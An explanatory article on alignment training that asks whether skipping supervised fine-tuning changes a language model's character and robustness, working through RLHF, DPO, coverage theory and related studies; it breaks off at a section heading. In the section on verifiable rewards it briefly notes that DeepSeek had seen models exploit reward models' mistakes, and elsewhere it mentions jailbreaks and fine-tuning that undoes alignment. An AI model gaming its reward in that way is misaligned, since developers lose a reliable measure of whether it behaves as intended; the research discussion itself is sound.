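# Does skipping supervised fine-tuning change the character and robustness of aligned language models?

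## What does supervised fine-tuning do, and what does it mean to skip it?

Developers first train a large language model to predict what comes next in a huge amount of text, mostly from web pages and books. The resulting base model has acquired a great deal of knowledge but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. If a user types in a question, the model may return anything that could follow that question in a document, including another question.

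Alignment training turns the base model into one that does what its developers and users want. It usually has two steps. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers to prompts. In preference training, it then learns from judgments that one answer is better than another. Some developers have skipped SFT. It is hard to determine how this affects the finished model's values, manner and honesty, and how well these persist under pressure, partly because people use "skipping SFT" for several quite different procedures.

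### One prompt, followed through the pipeline

In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* compared two models' responses to the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3, a base model, continued with requests to explain the theory of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. This is good text prediction, because a line like that on a web page is probably part of a list of similar lines. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that had gone through both alignment steps, began its answer with "People went to the moon".

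SFT does the first part of the work. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind InstructGPT, had a team of about 40 contractors write answers to roughly 13,000 prompts and trained GPT-3 to reproduce them. For the moon prompt, a contractor might write a few plain sentences about astronauts, and training would make those sentences more probable. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, give the quantity to minimise, which for a dataset of $N$ examples comes to

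$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the prompt and $y_i$ the answer in example $i$. The model's adjustable parameters are $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. (The $\pi$ stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a system that chooses actions.) The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the logarithm splits into a sum over tokens. Training raises the probability of each token in the example answer, given the tokens before it.

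Supervised fine-tuning has two known weaknesses. The first, which Jiang and colleagues point to, is distribution shift. The model trains on text written by others but in use has to continue its own, so an early mistake can lead it into text unlike its training examples, where errors compound. The second is that nothing in the loss function lowers the probability of bad answers. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) trained a small model of 350 million parameters on only the preferred answers in a dialogue dataset. The probability of the rejected answers rose too, because the model was learning what dialogue looks like but not which answer in each pair people preferred.

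Preference training supplies the missing push. Suppose that the fine-tuned model now produces two answers to the moon prompt, one in simple words and one about orbital mechanics, and a labeller picks the simple one. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings of four to nine answers per prompt and trained a reward model on them, which gives any answer a numerical score. For a single pair the loss is

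$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of comparisons, $\mathbb{E}$ an average over it, $x$ the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, $r_\phi$ the score from a reward model with parameters $\phi$, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ a function that turns a gap in scores into a probability. A gap of 1 means that the reward model expects people to prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time.

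Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to score well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]$$

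In this formula $\mathcal{D}$ supplies only prompts. The model being trained generates the answers $y$, which makes them on-policy data. The second term is the KL penalty. $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's answers. It is zero when the model assigns the same probabilities to answers as the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and grows as those probabilities diverge. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference. The penalty is included because a reward model is reliable only on answers like those it was trained on, and because without the penalty the model may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

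Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model. The RLHF objective has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy for a reward $r$, and $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore put the language model itself into the reward model's loss:

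$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_w)-\beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\rho_\theta(x,y)$ is the trained model's probability for an answer divided by the reference model's probability for the same answer. The other symbols mean the same as before. Each update pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, and pushes harder on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

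InstructGPT's recipe used the SFT model in four ways. It was the starting point for reinforcement learning and the reference model in the penalty. It generated most of the answers that labellers compared, and the reward model was a further-trained copy of it with a new output layer. An experiment that skips SFT needs a substitute for each of these uses, and two such experiments may use different substitutes.

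Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model, which was trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning, to plain GPT-3 85% of the time and to GPT-3 with a helpful prompt 71% of the time. The SFT-only model ranked between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. But Ouyang and colleagues did not test a model that went straight from GPT-3 to reinforcement learning, so their results show that preference training adds something to SFT, but not that SFT was necessary.

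### Pretraining is imitation too

The SFT loss is the same as the pretraining loss, except that SFT splits the text into prompt and answer. Both reward a model for giving high probability to text that somebody has already written. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) describes SFT as continued next-word training on a smaller and different body of text. For OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published every training stage, SFT used about 0.6 billion tokens, against 4 trillion in pretraining. Somebody chose the SFT text, unlike the pretraining text, so a developer who skips SFT removes the imitation of curated answers, but the model still learns to imitate web text in pretraining.

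How much this matters depends on what the web contains, which now includes text written by AI assistants. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek's account of its reasoning models, says that DeepSeek-V3-Base was pretrained on plain web pages and e-books, with no machine-written text deliberately added. But DeepSeek found that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models. So this base model had probably imitated a fair amount of assistant output before any alignment training.

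Šekrst's study compares OLMo 2, whose pretraining text includes assistant transcripts, with Pythia, an older family of models trained on a corpus from before such transcripts were common. Stock chatbot denials of consciousness were almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the fine-tuning data, and SFT made a first-person AI voice the default. The models were small, with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and the pattern may differ in larger ones. The most likely interpretation is that pretraining can make the assistant one of many characters a model can play, and SFT makes it the one the model plays without being asked.

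*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) also offers some evidence from inside a large model. Anthropic researchers broke the internal activity of Claude 3 Sonnet into separate "features", using data that contained no chat-format text. One feature responds strongly to chat-format prompts, and in pretraining text it seems to represent dialogue and the notion of assistants. The researchers only speculate that it helps produce the model's assistant persona. If they are right, fine-tuning built that persona partly out of a concept the model already had.

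SFT still matters, because even a small amount of training can determine which of a model's many possible behaviours users see, and character may well be mostly a matter of which behaviours those are. OpenAI said in 2022 that its whole alignment procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, and suggested that the procedure "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had.

### Early attempts to do without it

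Anthropic skipped supervised fine-tuning (SFT) early on. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) notes that OpenAI's InstructGPT had an SFT stage, whereas Anthropic's fine-tuning happened "purely through RL".

Their starting model was not a plain base model, though. It had gone through context distillation, a technique from the same laboratory's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Two of the researchers wrote a prompt of fourteen invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. With this text in front of it, a base model behaved like that assistant. It often steered away from harmful requests, although none of the conversations showed a refusal. The researchers then trained the model to behave without the prompt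 as it had behaved with it, by minimising

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\left[p_0(X\mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\right]$$

where $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is text from a large corpus, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ the one in training. The targets are the original model's own predictions when it has read $C$, so no human-written answers are involved beyond the fourteen conversations.

Bai and colleagues call this much more like prompting than like SFT. That is fair in terms of quantity, since fourteen conversations are very few next to InstructGPT's 13,000 prompts. But it still trains the model towards a character that somebody wrote down. If direct training strictly means preference or reward training that starts from an untouched base model, the 2022 assistant doesn't qualify.

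DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in January 2025, was trained with reinforcement learning directly from a base model. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the journal version of DeepSeek's report, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) say they skipped SFT because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They argue that human solutions often leave out the checking and reconsidering that a model needs to learn. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and interest in skipping SFT grew quickly afterwards.

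DeepSeek skipped SFT for R1-Zero but used it again for DeepSeek-R1, the more polished model. It fine-tuned R1 first on a few thousand conversational examples and later on a larger set, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) puts at about 800,000 samples. R1-Zero was not fine-tuned on example answers, but its prompt template always opened by describing a conversation between a User and an Assistant, so the prompt still gave it a role.

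### Four procedures with one name

| Procedure | Examples | Where the training answers come from | What marks an answer as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation merged into the preference loss | ORPO, CPO | other people or models | being the preferred example |
| Offline preference training on the base model | DPO, KTO | usually other people or models | comparisons or labels |
| Online reinforcement learning against a reward model | RLHF from the base model | the model itself | a learned score |
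| Online reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | the model itself | an automatic check |

Hong and colleagues' odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) adds a penalty on rejected answers to the ordinary SFT loss and trains the model in one run, with no reference model. Contrastive preference optimization (CPO) also combines an SFT loss with a preference loss. These methods remove the separate SFT stage but still train the model to imitate curated answers, so they cannot show what a model is like without that imitation.

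Offline training on the base model is a less clean break from SFT than it looks. With DPO, the base model serves as both starting point and reference, but Rafailov and colleagues advise against this. When no SFT model exists, they first fit the reference model to the preferred answers, which is itself SFT. Even without that step, the data still contains preferred answers, often written by a stronger model, and half of every DPO update pushes their probability up. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) doesn't need pairs of answers. According to *InstructionCP* (2024), it only needs each answer to be labeled desirable or undesirable.

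Online reinforcement learning against a reward model best fits the question about character, because the model trains only on its own answers and human preferences influence it only through a score. The difficulty is that a base model may respond to the moon prompt with four more requests. The reward model then has no good answer to score highly, and it has probably never scored such text before. Bai and colleagues had a mild form of this problem. Almost all their comparisons involved answers from their largest model, and smaller models, whose answers looked different, were harder to keep stable in training.

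Training with verifiable rewards uses no preference signal. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning inside the right tags. It left learned reward models out of this training because it had seen models exploit the reward models' mistakes. The rewards it used don't depend on politeness, politics or whether the model helps with a crime, so R1-Zero's behavior in those areas comes from its base model, its template or a side effect of learning mathematics. R1-Zero, the most famous case of skipping SFT, is therefore rather weak evidence about whether preferences alone can give a model good values.

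### What researchers measure

"Character" covers the stances a model takes on value-laden questions, its tone, and its honesty. Researchers measure stances by asking the model such questions and recording which side its answers take. A shift in those answers during training is called value drift. Tone includes details such as pronoun choice. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid the first person while solving problems, whereas R1 more often writes "I" because DeepSeek chose to use the first person in its SFT examples to please users. DeepSeek concedes that this choice may lead users to trust the model more than it deserves.

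Honesty is the hardest of these to measure. Strictly, it means saying what one believes, and Ouyang and colleagues note that they could not determine what a model believes. They measured truthfulness instead, using a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions and tasks, such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the source text. InstructGPT made things up in 21% of the source-text tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-3. A model can improve on such tests by becoming more careful or by learning to decline questions, without becoming more honest in the strict sense.

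"Robustness" means that good behaviour holds up when conditions change. Attackers may use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's training. Ordinary users may enter inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a non-English instruction to InstructGPT, whose training data was over 96% English. Anyone who can retrain a model may undo its alignment with further fine-tuning, a risk that Guo and colleagues raise for their own publicly available model. Bai and colleagues instead use "robustness" to mean how far one can optimise against a reward model before its scores stop tracking human judgment. This is a property of the reward model, and a language model trained against it could still be easy to jailbreak even if the scores tracked human judgment throughout training.

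Differences in prompt format can distort comparisons between models trained with and without SFT. A base model, or one that has had little alignment training, may not answer a question about its values unless the prompt sets up a conversation. Experimenters therefore supply a template, which partly shapes the answers. Šekrst found that removing the chat template from fine-tuned models made their self-descriptions revert most of the way to base-model behaviour, a bigger effect than any rewording of the questions. If one model gets its usual template and the other gets a bare prompt, the difference between their answers may have little to do with SFT.

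## What does theory predict when the starting model changes?

Skipping SFT usually changes both the reference model in the KL penalty and the model from which training starts. In theory, the reference model affects what model training would produce if it worked perfectly, while the starting model affects whether actual training produces that model.

### Where perfect training would end

The exact solution to the RLHF objective, on which DPO relies, takes only a few lines to derive. For a single prompt $x$, both terms of the objective are averages over the model's answers, so one can merge them:

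$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator on the right would be a probability distribution if its values added up to one. Dividing it by their sum, $Z(x)$, turns it into a distribution $\pi^*$, and the objective becomes

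$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\right]$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. So the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof along these lines and notes that the same argument justifies variational inference, a standard way to approximate Bayesian calculations. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) had already emphasized this connection in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They treat the reference model as a prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence, and the ideal trained model as the posterior. A smaller $\beta$ gives the evidence more weight.

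An invented example shows what this implies for SFT. Suppose a user asks for help with a crime, and a model can only refuse and explain why, refuse bluntly, or comply. The reward model gives both refusals a score of 1 and compliance a score of −1. The base model nearly always complies, whereas the SFT model usually gives a reasoned refusal.

With $\beta=0.5$, ideal training multiplies the weight of each refusal by $e^{2}\approx7.39$ and the weight of compliance by $e^{-2}\approx0.135$. For the base model, this changes the weights from 0.02, 0.08 and 0.90 to 0.148, 0.591 and 0.122. Dividing each by their sum, 0.861, gives the probabilities in the table.

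| | Reasoned refusal | Blunt refusal | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Base model as reference | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| Optimum with β = 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Optimum with β = 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | almost 0 |
| SFT model as reference | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Optimum with β = 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Optimum with β = 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.14 | almost 0 |

At $\beta=0.5$, skipping SFT causes a safety problem, because the model trained from the base reference still complies 14% of the time. Weakening the penalty to $\beta=0.1$ fixes this by reducing compliance to below one in ten million for both models. But at any $\beta$, the ratio of reasoned to blunt refusals is 1:4 with the base reference and 6:1 with the SFT reference, because training moves probability between answers with different rewards but keeps the reference model's proportions among answers with equal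 rewards.

Probably the most useful prediction in this area is that the starting model matters most for traits the training doesn't score. Labellers directly compare whether a model refuses, so enough preference training should make up for a poor reference model there. If nobody scores tone, it should carry over from the reference model. The prediction is stronger for verifiable rewards, where the ideal policy keeps the base model's mix of manners and attitudes among equally correct solutions to a mathematics problem.

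Real reward models, though, rarely give two different answers exactly the same score. Moving the base model's ratio from 1:4 to 6:1, a 24-fold increase, requires a reward gap of $\beta\ln 24$, or about 1.6 points at $\beta=0.5$ and 0.3 points at $\beta=0.1$. If labellers consistently liked explanations, their preferences could therefore produce the same shift as SFT here. A small $\beta$ also magnifies unintended differences in reward. At $\beta=0.1$, a reward model that accidentally scores blunt refusals 0.1 points higher multiplies their odds by 2.7.

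### What the formula leaves out

The formula does not include the starting model. If a developer started from an SFT model but penalised departures from the base model, the ideal result would still match the base row of the table, with its blunt refusals. Few people would expect that result after a training run of ordinary length, because actual training stops before reaching the ideal the formula describes.

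There is some evidence that the stopping point of training matters more than the KL penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an analysis of the safety of models trained to predict text, notes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance. If so, a trained model stays near its starting model largely because training is short. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian account doesn't explain why reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence in Anthropic's early RLHF runs.

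Without a KL penalty, the theory predicts much less. Korbak and colleagues show that the optimum then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or answers if several tie. In the example, the two refusals tie, so every mixture of them is equally good, and the mixture the model learns depends on how training proceeds.

In the simplest policy-gradient training, with exact gradients and one adjustable number (a logit) for each reply, each step raises a refusal's logit in proportion to its current probability, so the more likely refusal increases its lead. By the time compliance has fallen to 1%, blunt refusals outnumber reasoned ones by about 88 to 1 if training began from the base model, while reasoned refusals lead by about 33 to 1 if it began from the SFT model. An update rule that instead multiplied each probability by the exponential of its reward would leave the ratios at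 4 to 1 in favor of blunt refusals from the base model and 6 to 1 in favor of reasoned ones from the SFT model. Both rules approach the maximum reward. A real network shares its parameters among all its answers, which makes the change in these ratios harder to predict. In algorithms that also learn a value function (an estimate of future reward), errors in that estimate can misdirect training, a known problem in control tasks.

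### Can training find the good answers?

Online reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model produces. Many recent systems, including DeepSeek-R1-Zero, sample a group of answers to each prompt and compare each answer's reward with the group's average. If every answer fails an automatic check, they all get the same reward, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from that group.

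If a good answer has probability $p$, a group of 16 independent samples contains at least one with probability

$$1-(1-p)^{16}$$

For $p=0.001$ this is about 1.6%, so a developer would need around 63 groups to see one success. For $p=0.1$ it is 81%. A little SFT that lifts $p$ from the lower figure to the higher one makes useful groups about fifty times as common. (With $k$ in place of 16, the expression is pass@k for a single prompt.)

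These odds are better than they look, because $p$ varies from prompt to prompt. Learning from easy prompts may raise a model's chances on hard ones. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) found that in mathematics training, a checkpoint's pass@k before reinforcement learning tracked its pass@k afterwards, and that larger groups did not change the final outcome.

Graded rewards ease the problem considerably. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, independently. Its chance of completing all ten is about 0.001, so a pass/fail reward is informative in only 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts. If the reward is instead the number of correct steps, the best attempt in a group typically gets seven or eight right, while the average attempt gets five. Almost every group then contains something to reinforce, and each improvement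 makes the next one more likely.

A reward model's score is also graded, which should make direct training on preferences easier to start than direct training on pass/fail checks. With the crime request, a reply that complies but warns the user might score slightly higher than one that complies cheerfully, and further training could move the model towards refusal. But this works only if the reward model scores less bad answers above worse ones, which is doubtful when it has never scored text like a base model's.

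### Coverage

Theorists call the quantity behind these calculations coverage: how much probability a model already places on good answers. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it with a coefficient

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

which is the largest factor by which ideal training would have to multiply any answer's probability. Informally, it is the number of answers one must draw from the reference model before a high reward turns up by chance. A small coefficient means good coverage. In the crime example with $\beta=0.1$, it is 10 for the base model and 1.4 for the SFT model. For a pass/fail task with $p=0.001$ and the same $\beta$, it is about 957.

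Foster and colleagues prove that the number of samples any algorithm in their framework must draw is at least on the order of

$$\min\left\{C_{\text{cov}},\;e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\right\}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The second quantity is there because the KL penalty caps how far ideal training can raise any answer's probability. A strong penalty makes the problem easier, but only by giving up on rare answers.

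Ordinary online methods wait for good answers to turn up, so the number of samples and the number of reward judgments both grow with the coverage coefficient. An algorithm that deliberately seeks out unfamiliar answers can make the number of judgments independent of coverage, but the lower bound on samples still applies. This helps when people supply the judgments, since their time is expensive, but it doesn't solve the problem for a developer whose model almost never writes a good answer. The proofs cover a simplified class of models, roughly a network in which only the last layer learns. A similar lower bound probably holds for full networks, though they can also generalise from one prompt to another in ways the simplified class doesn't capture.

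Good coverage does not require SFT. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) shows theoretically that ordinary next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage, and that coverage improves faster than the prediction loss. Pretraining on enough relevant text could therefore provide the coverage that a short SFT stage otherwise would. SFT may even reduce coverage for some tasks, because it raises the probability of answers that resemble its examples and lowers the probability of others. If the best solutions look nothing like the examples, they become harder to find. DeepSeek skipped SFT in R1-Zero because it suspected something similar.

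### Why DPO can fail on a base model

DPO avoids the exploration problem because its dataset supplies the good answers, so it samples nothing during training. Skipping SFT still causes other difficulties for DPO, the first being that its loss depends only on the gap between two answers.

The base model in the example gives the reasoned refusal a probability of 0.02 and compliance 0.90. If training on a single preference for the reasoned refusal lowers both to 0.01, the preferred answer's probability halves, but the rejected answer's falls ninetyfold. The gap between their log-ratios therefore grows from 0 to $\ln 45\approx3.8$. With $\beta=0.5$, the DPO loss drops from 0.69 to 0.14, even though the other 98% of the probability may have gone to the blunt refusal or to some reply that nobody has rated.

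*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls a fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement". *DPO-Shift* (2025) found the same fall on test data, so it isn't limited to the training examples.

Where the lost probability goes depends partly on the softmax function, which turns a model's logits into probabilities. When gradient descent lowers the probability of one answer, it raises the logit of each other answer in proportion to its own current probability, so the answer the model was already most likely to write gains the most. If the rejected answer was already improbable, lowering its probability further does little except concentrate more probability on that most likely answer. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on how training examples influence one another, analyses this "squeezing effect". *Sharpness-Aware Minimization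 in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) likewise attributes the falling probability of preferred answers to training against rejected ones.

A base model trained on somebody else's preference data is highly vulnerable to this. Both the preferred and the rejected answers read like an assistant's replies, so the model assigns low probability to both. The thesis proposes training on both answers before DPO to make the rejected one more probable. This is an unusual SFT stage because it teaches the model to write bad answers as well as good ones. Its benefit comes from making the preference data more probable under the model and has little to do with the quality of the examples.

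SFT does not generally prevent displacement. Razin and colleagues ran one of the few direct comparisons, using DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers, with and without a preceding round of SFT. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the largest fall in the probability of "Yes" was from 0.94 to 0.10 without SFT and from 0.99 to 0.03 with it. For Gemma-2B, the fall was larger without SFT. For OLMo-1B, trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.98 to 0.85 without SFT and from 0.85 to 0.01 with it. Words opposite in meaning to the preferred answer, such as "Yes" when it was "No", gained probability in all three models with SFT but only in Gemma-2B without it. One-word answers are very different from real dialogue, but the experiment rules out the simple explanation that skipping SFT causes displacement.

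They attribute this to similarity between the two answers. Each word has a vector inside the model, and training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" pushes its internal state along the difference between the two vectors. Most of what the words share, including their negative meaning, cancels out, and what is left may point towards "Yes". The same thing happened with full-length answers when Razin and colleagues tried to use DPO to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more unsafe requests. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals, and the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Pairs of two compliant replies also lowered it. This is a problem for collecting preference pairs from a base model, since a model that complies 90% of the time will mostly produce pairs in which both replies comply.

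Another problem is that DPO measures progress relative to the reference model, so a model can reduce the loss while still preferring the worse response. In the example, the base reference makes compliance 45 times as likely as the reasoned refusal. By the time training has made the two equally likely, the weight on that pair has fallen from 0.5 to 0.13. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) calls this "premature satisfaction". The SFT reference already makes the reasoned refusal twice as likely as compliance, so the same drop in weight does much less damage.

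*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) tests DPO with bad reference models. It fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on rejected answers, using 20% to 40% of the dataset, and then applied DPO with clean data. Performance fell in every case, and fell further when more of the dataset was used for the rejected answers. A deliberately spoiled chat model is only a rough stand-in for a base model, because a base model is unhelpful for other reasons.

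Results on real base models mostly agree with the theory. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) found in *Balancing the Budget* that DPO struggled to teach a base model step-by-step mathematics until they spent up to a tenth of the data budget on SFT. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a small model inclined to comply reached a perfect DPO margin, but its freely written answers did not change.

### Does the fault lie in the data's coverage?

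*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO needs "global coverage", meaning that the reference model must give reasonable probability to every response that any candidate policy might produce. For online RLHF, it is enough for the reference model to cover policies within a limited KL divergence of itself.

Their proof uses three responses, of which the reference model produces only two. Suppose that DPO underestimates the rewards of those two by a small amount $\delta$. Their probabilities then add up to $e^{-\delta/\beta}$ instead of one, and the remainder goes to the third response, about which the data contains no information. With $\delta=0.05$, the remainder is about 10% at $\beta=0.5$ and 39% at $\beta=0.1$. Since the reference model gives the third response zero probability, the KL divergence is infinite. Online RLHF avoids this because it samples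 from the model being trained and applies the KL penalty to those samples. If the reward model's scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$, the divergence can't exceed $2R'/\beta$.

This isn't clearly an argument for SFT, because global coverage doesn't obviously favour an SFT model. A base model spreads its probability over every sort of text, while SFT concentrates it and probably makes the least likely responses even less likely. A base model does lack coverage of good answers, which is what Foster and colleagues measure. The theorem also assumes that the comparisons come from the reference model. A ready-made dataset of assistant replies doesn't come from a base model, so running DPO on that data from a base model doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Rafailov and colleagues advised fitting the reference model to the preferred answers first to reduce this mismatch.

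Song and colleagues also show that a model can improve while the probabilities of both answers in a comparison fall. They simulated 100 responses described by 16 shared features and trained the learner on comparisons among only 50 of them, leaving out the best response. DPO and online reinforcement learning both lowered the probability of preferred responses and raised that of the unseen best one, because the features it shared with the training responses indicated that it was good. When the responses shared no features, DPO raised the probability of unseen responses regardless of their quality. Whether such a fall is good for a base model therefore depends on whether the features it learned in pretraining connect the answers in the dataset to better ones outside it.

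Song and colleagues argued that global coverage is both necessary and sufficient for DPO. A later paper, *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), constructs a case in which DPO learns the wrong preferences despite global coverage, unlimited data and perfect optimisation. The model in this case is too limited to represent the true rewards, and what it learns depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data. The two results are compatible because the sufficiency proof assumes that DPO has already learned the rewards accurately. However, the later result means that a better reference model can't guarantee a good outcome.

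### Why does reinforcement learning help at all?

If DPO and RLHF share an ideal solution, it is puzzling that online training so often performs better. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) makes this more puzzling by proving that the two have the same optima, whatever the coverage of the data, when the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards and optimisation is exact. Sampling from the model can't add information about what people prefer, because the reward model that scores the samples was trained only on the original comparisons.

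They then compared offline and online DPO on summarisation, using the same starting model, human data and optimiser for both. The online version sampled 25 summaries per prompt and paired the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest as new training data. It still clearly outperformed the offline version.

Swamy, who also worked on the coverage paper, now thinks that coverage is only part of the explanation. Song and colleagues had added a KL penalty, computed on the model's own samples, to DPO. This raised the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 44.4% to 50.5%, but did not close the gap with full online reinforcement learning. In the newer experiments, the gap remained even though both versions used the same form of regularisation.

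Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging text is easier than writing it. A reward model has to learn only what makes a summary good, which may be a fairly simple rule, and reinforcement learning then searches among the policies that are best under some simple rule. DPO has to search directly among all possible policies. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the policy.

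If this is right, it favours online reinforcement learning as the way to skip SFT, because a rule such as "don't help with crimes" is much simpler than the skill of declining gracefully. However, their experiments don't test that route, because all their policies and reward models started from an SFT model.

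## Can preference signals alone turn a base model into an assistant?

Preference signals alone can broadly turn a base model into an assistant, at least when the model is small. Several models of 7 or 8 billion parameters have learned to hold a decent conversation through reinforcement learning against a reward model, with no SFT stage. But in the closest comparison, training on a few thousand SFT examples first produced a better assistant, and offline preference training on a base model often hardly works. It is less clear how much of SFT's advantage comes from SFT itself and how much from the stronger models that wrote the examples.

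### How far does a prompt get?

A base model with the right prompt is a fairly good assistant. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2024) introduced a prompt called URIAL, with general instructions and three example exchanges, about 1,000 tokens in all. One example lists sources of renewable energy, and another politely refuses to explain how to torture a friend who stole money. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded answers to 1,000 requests on a scale from 1 to 5.

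The base model Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 with a bare question-and-answer template and 4.33 with the URIAL prompt. Its official chat version, trained with RLHF, averaged slightly higher, at 4.47. But the Mistral 7B base model scored 4.63 with URIAL, higher than the 4.44 scored by Mistral-7B-Instruct, the developer's own SFT version.

Safety depended heavily on which examples the prompt contained. Llama-2-7B scored 1.57 for safety with the bare template and only 1.97 with three ordinary examples. URIAL raised the score to 4.29, and a longer prompt of eight examples, including an additional safety example, raised it to 4.97.

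Lin and colleagues also looked at which words alignment training changes. They had Llama-2-7B-chat write answers and checked, at each token, what the base model would have chosen after the same preceding text. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that differed mostly related to style and caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry".

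These percentages understate the effect of alignment training. The base model was continuing text that an aligned model had already started, and the two models disagreed most near the beginning of an answer. A single early "cannot" can also turn compliance into refusal. Still, the result suggests that preference training needs to add little knowledge to a base model and mainly has to make one way of answering the default.

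### Mistral-Plus

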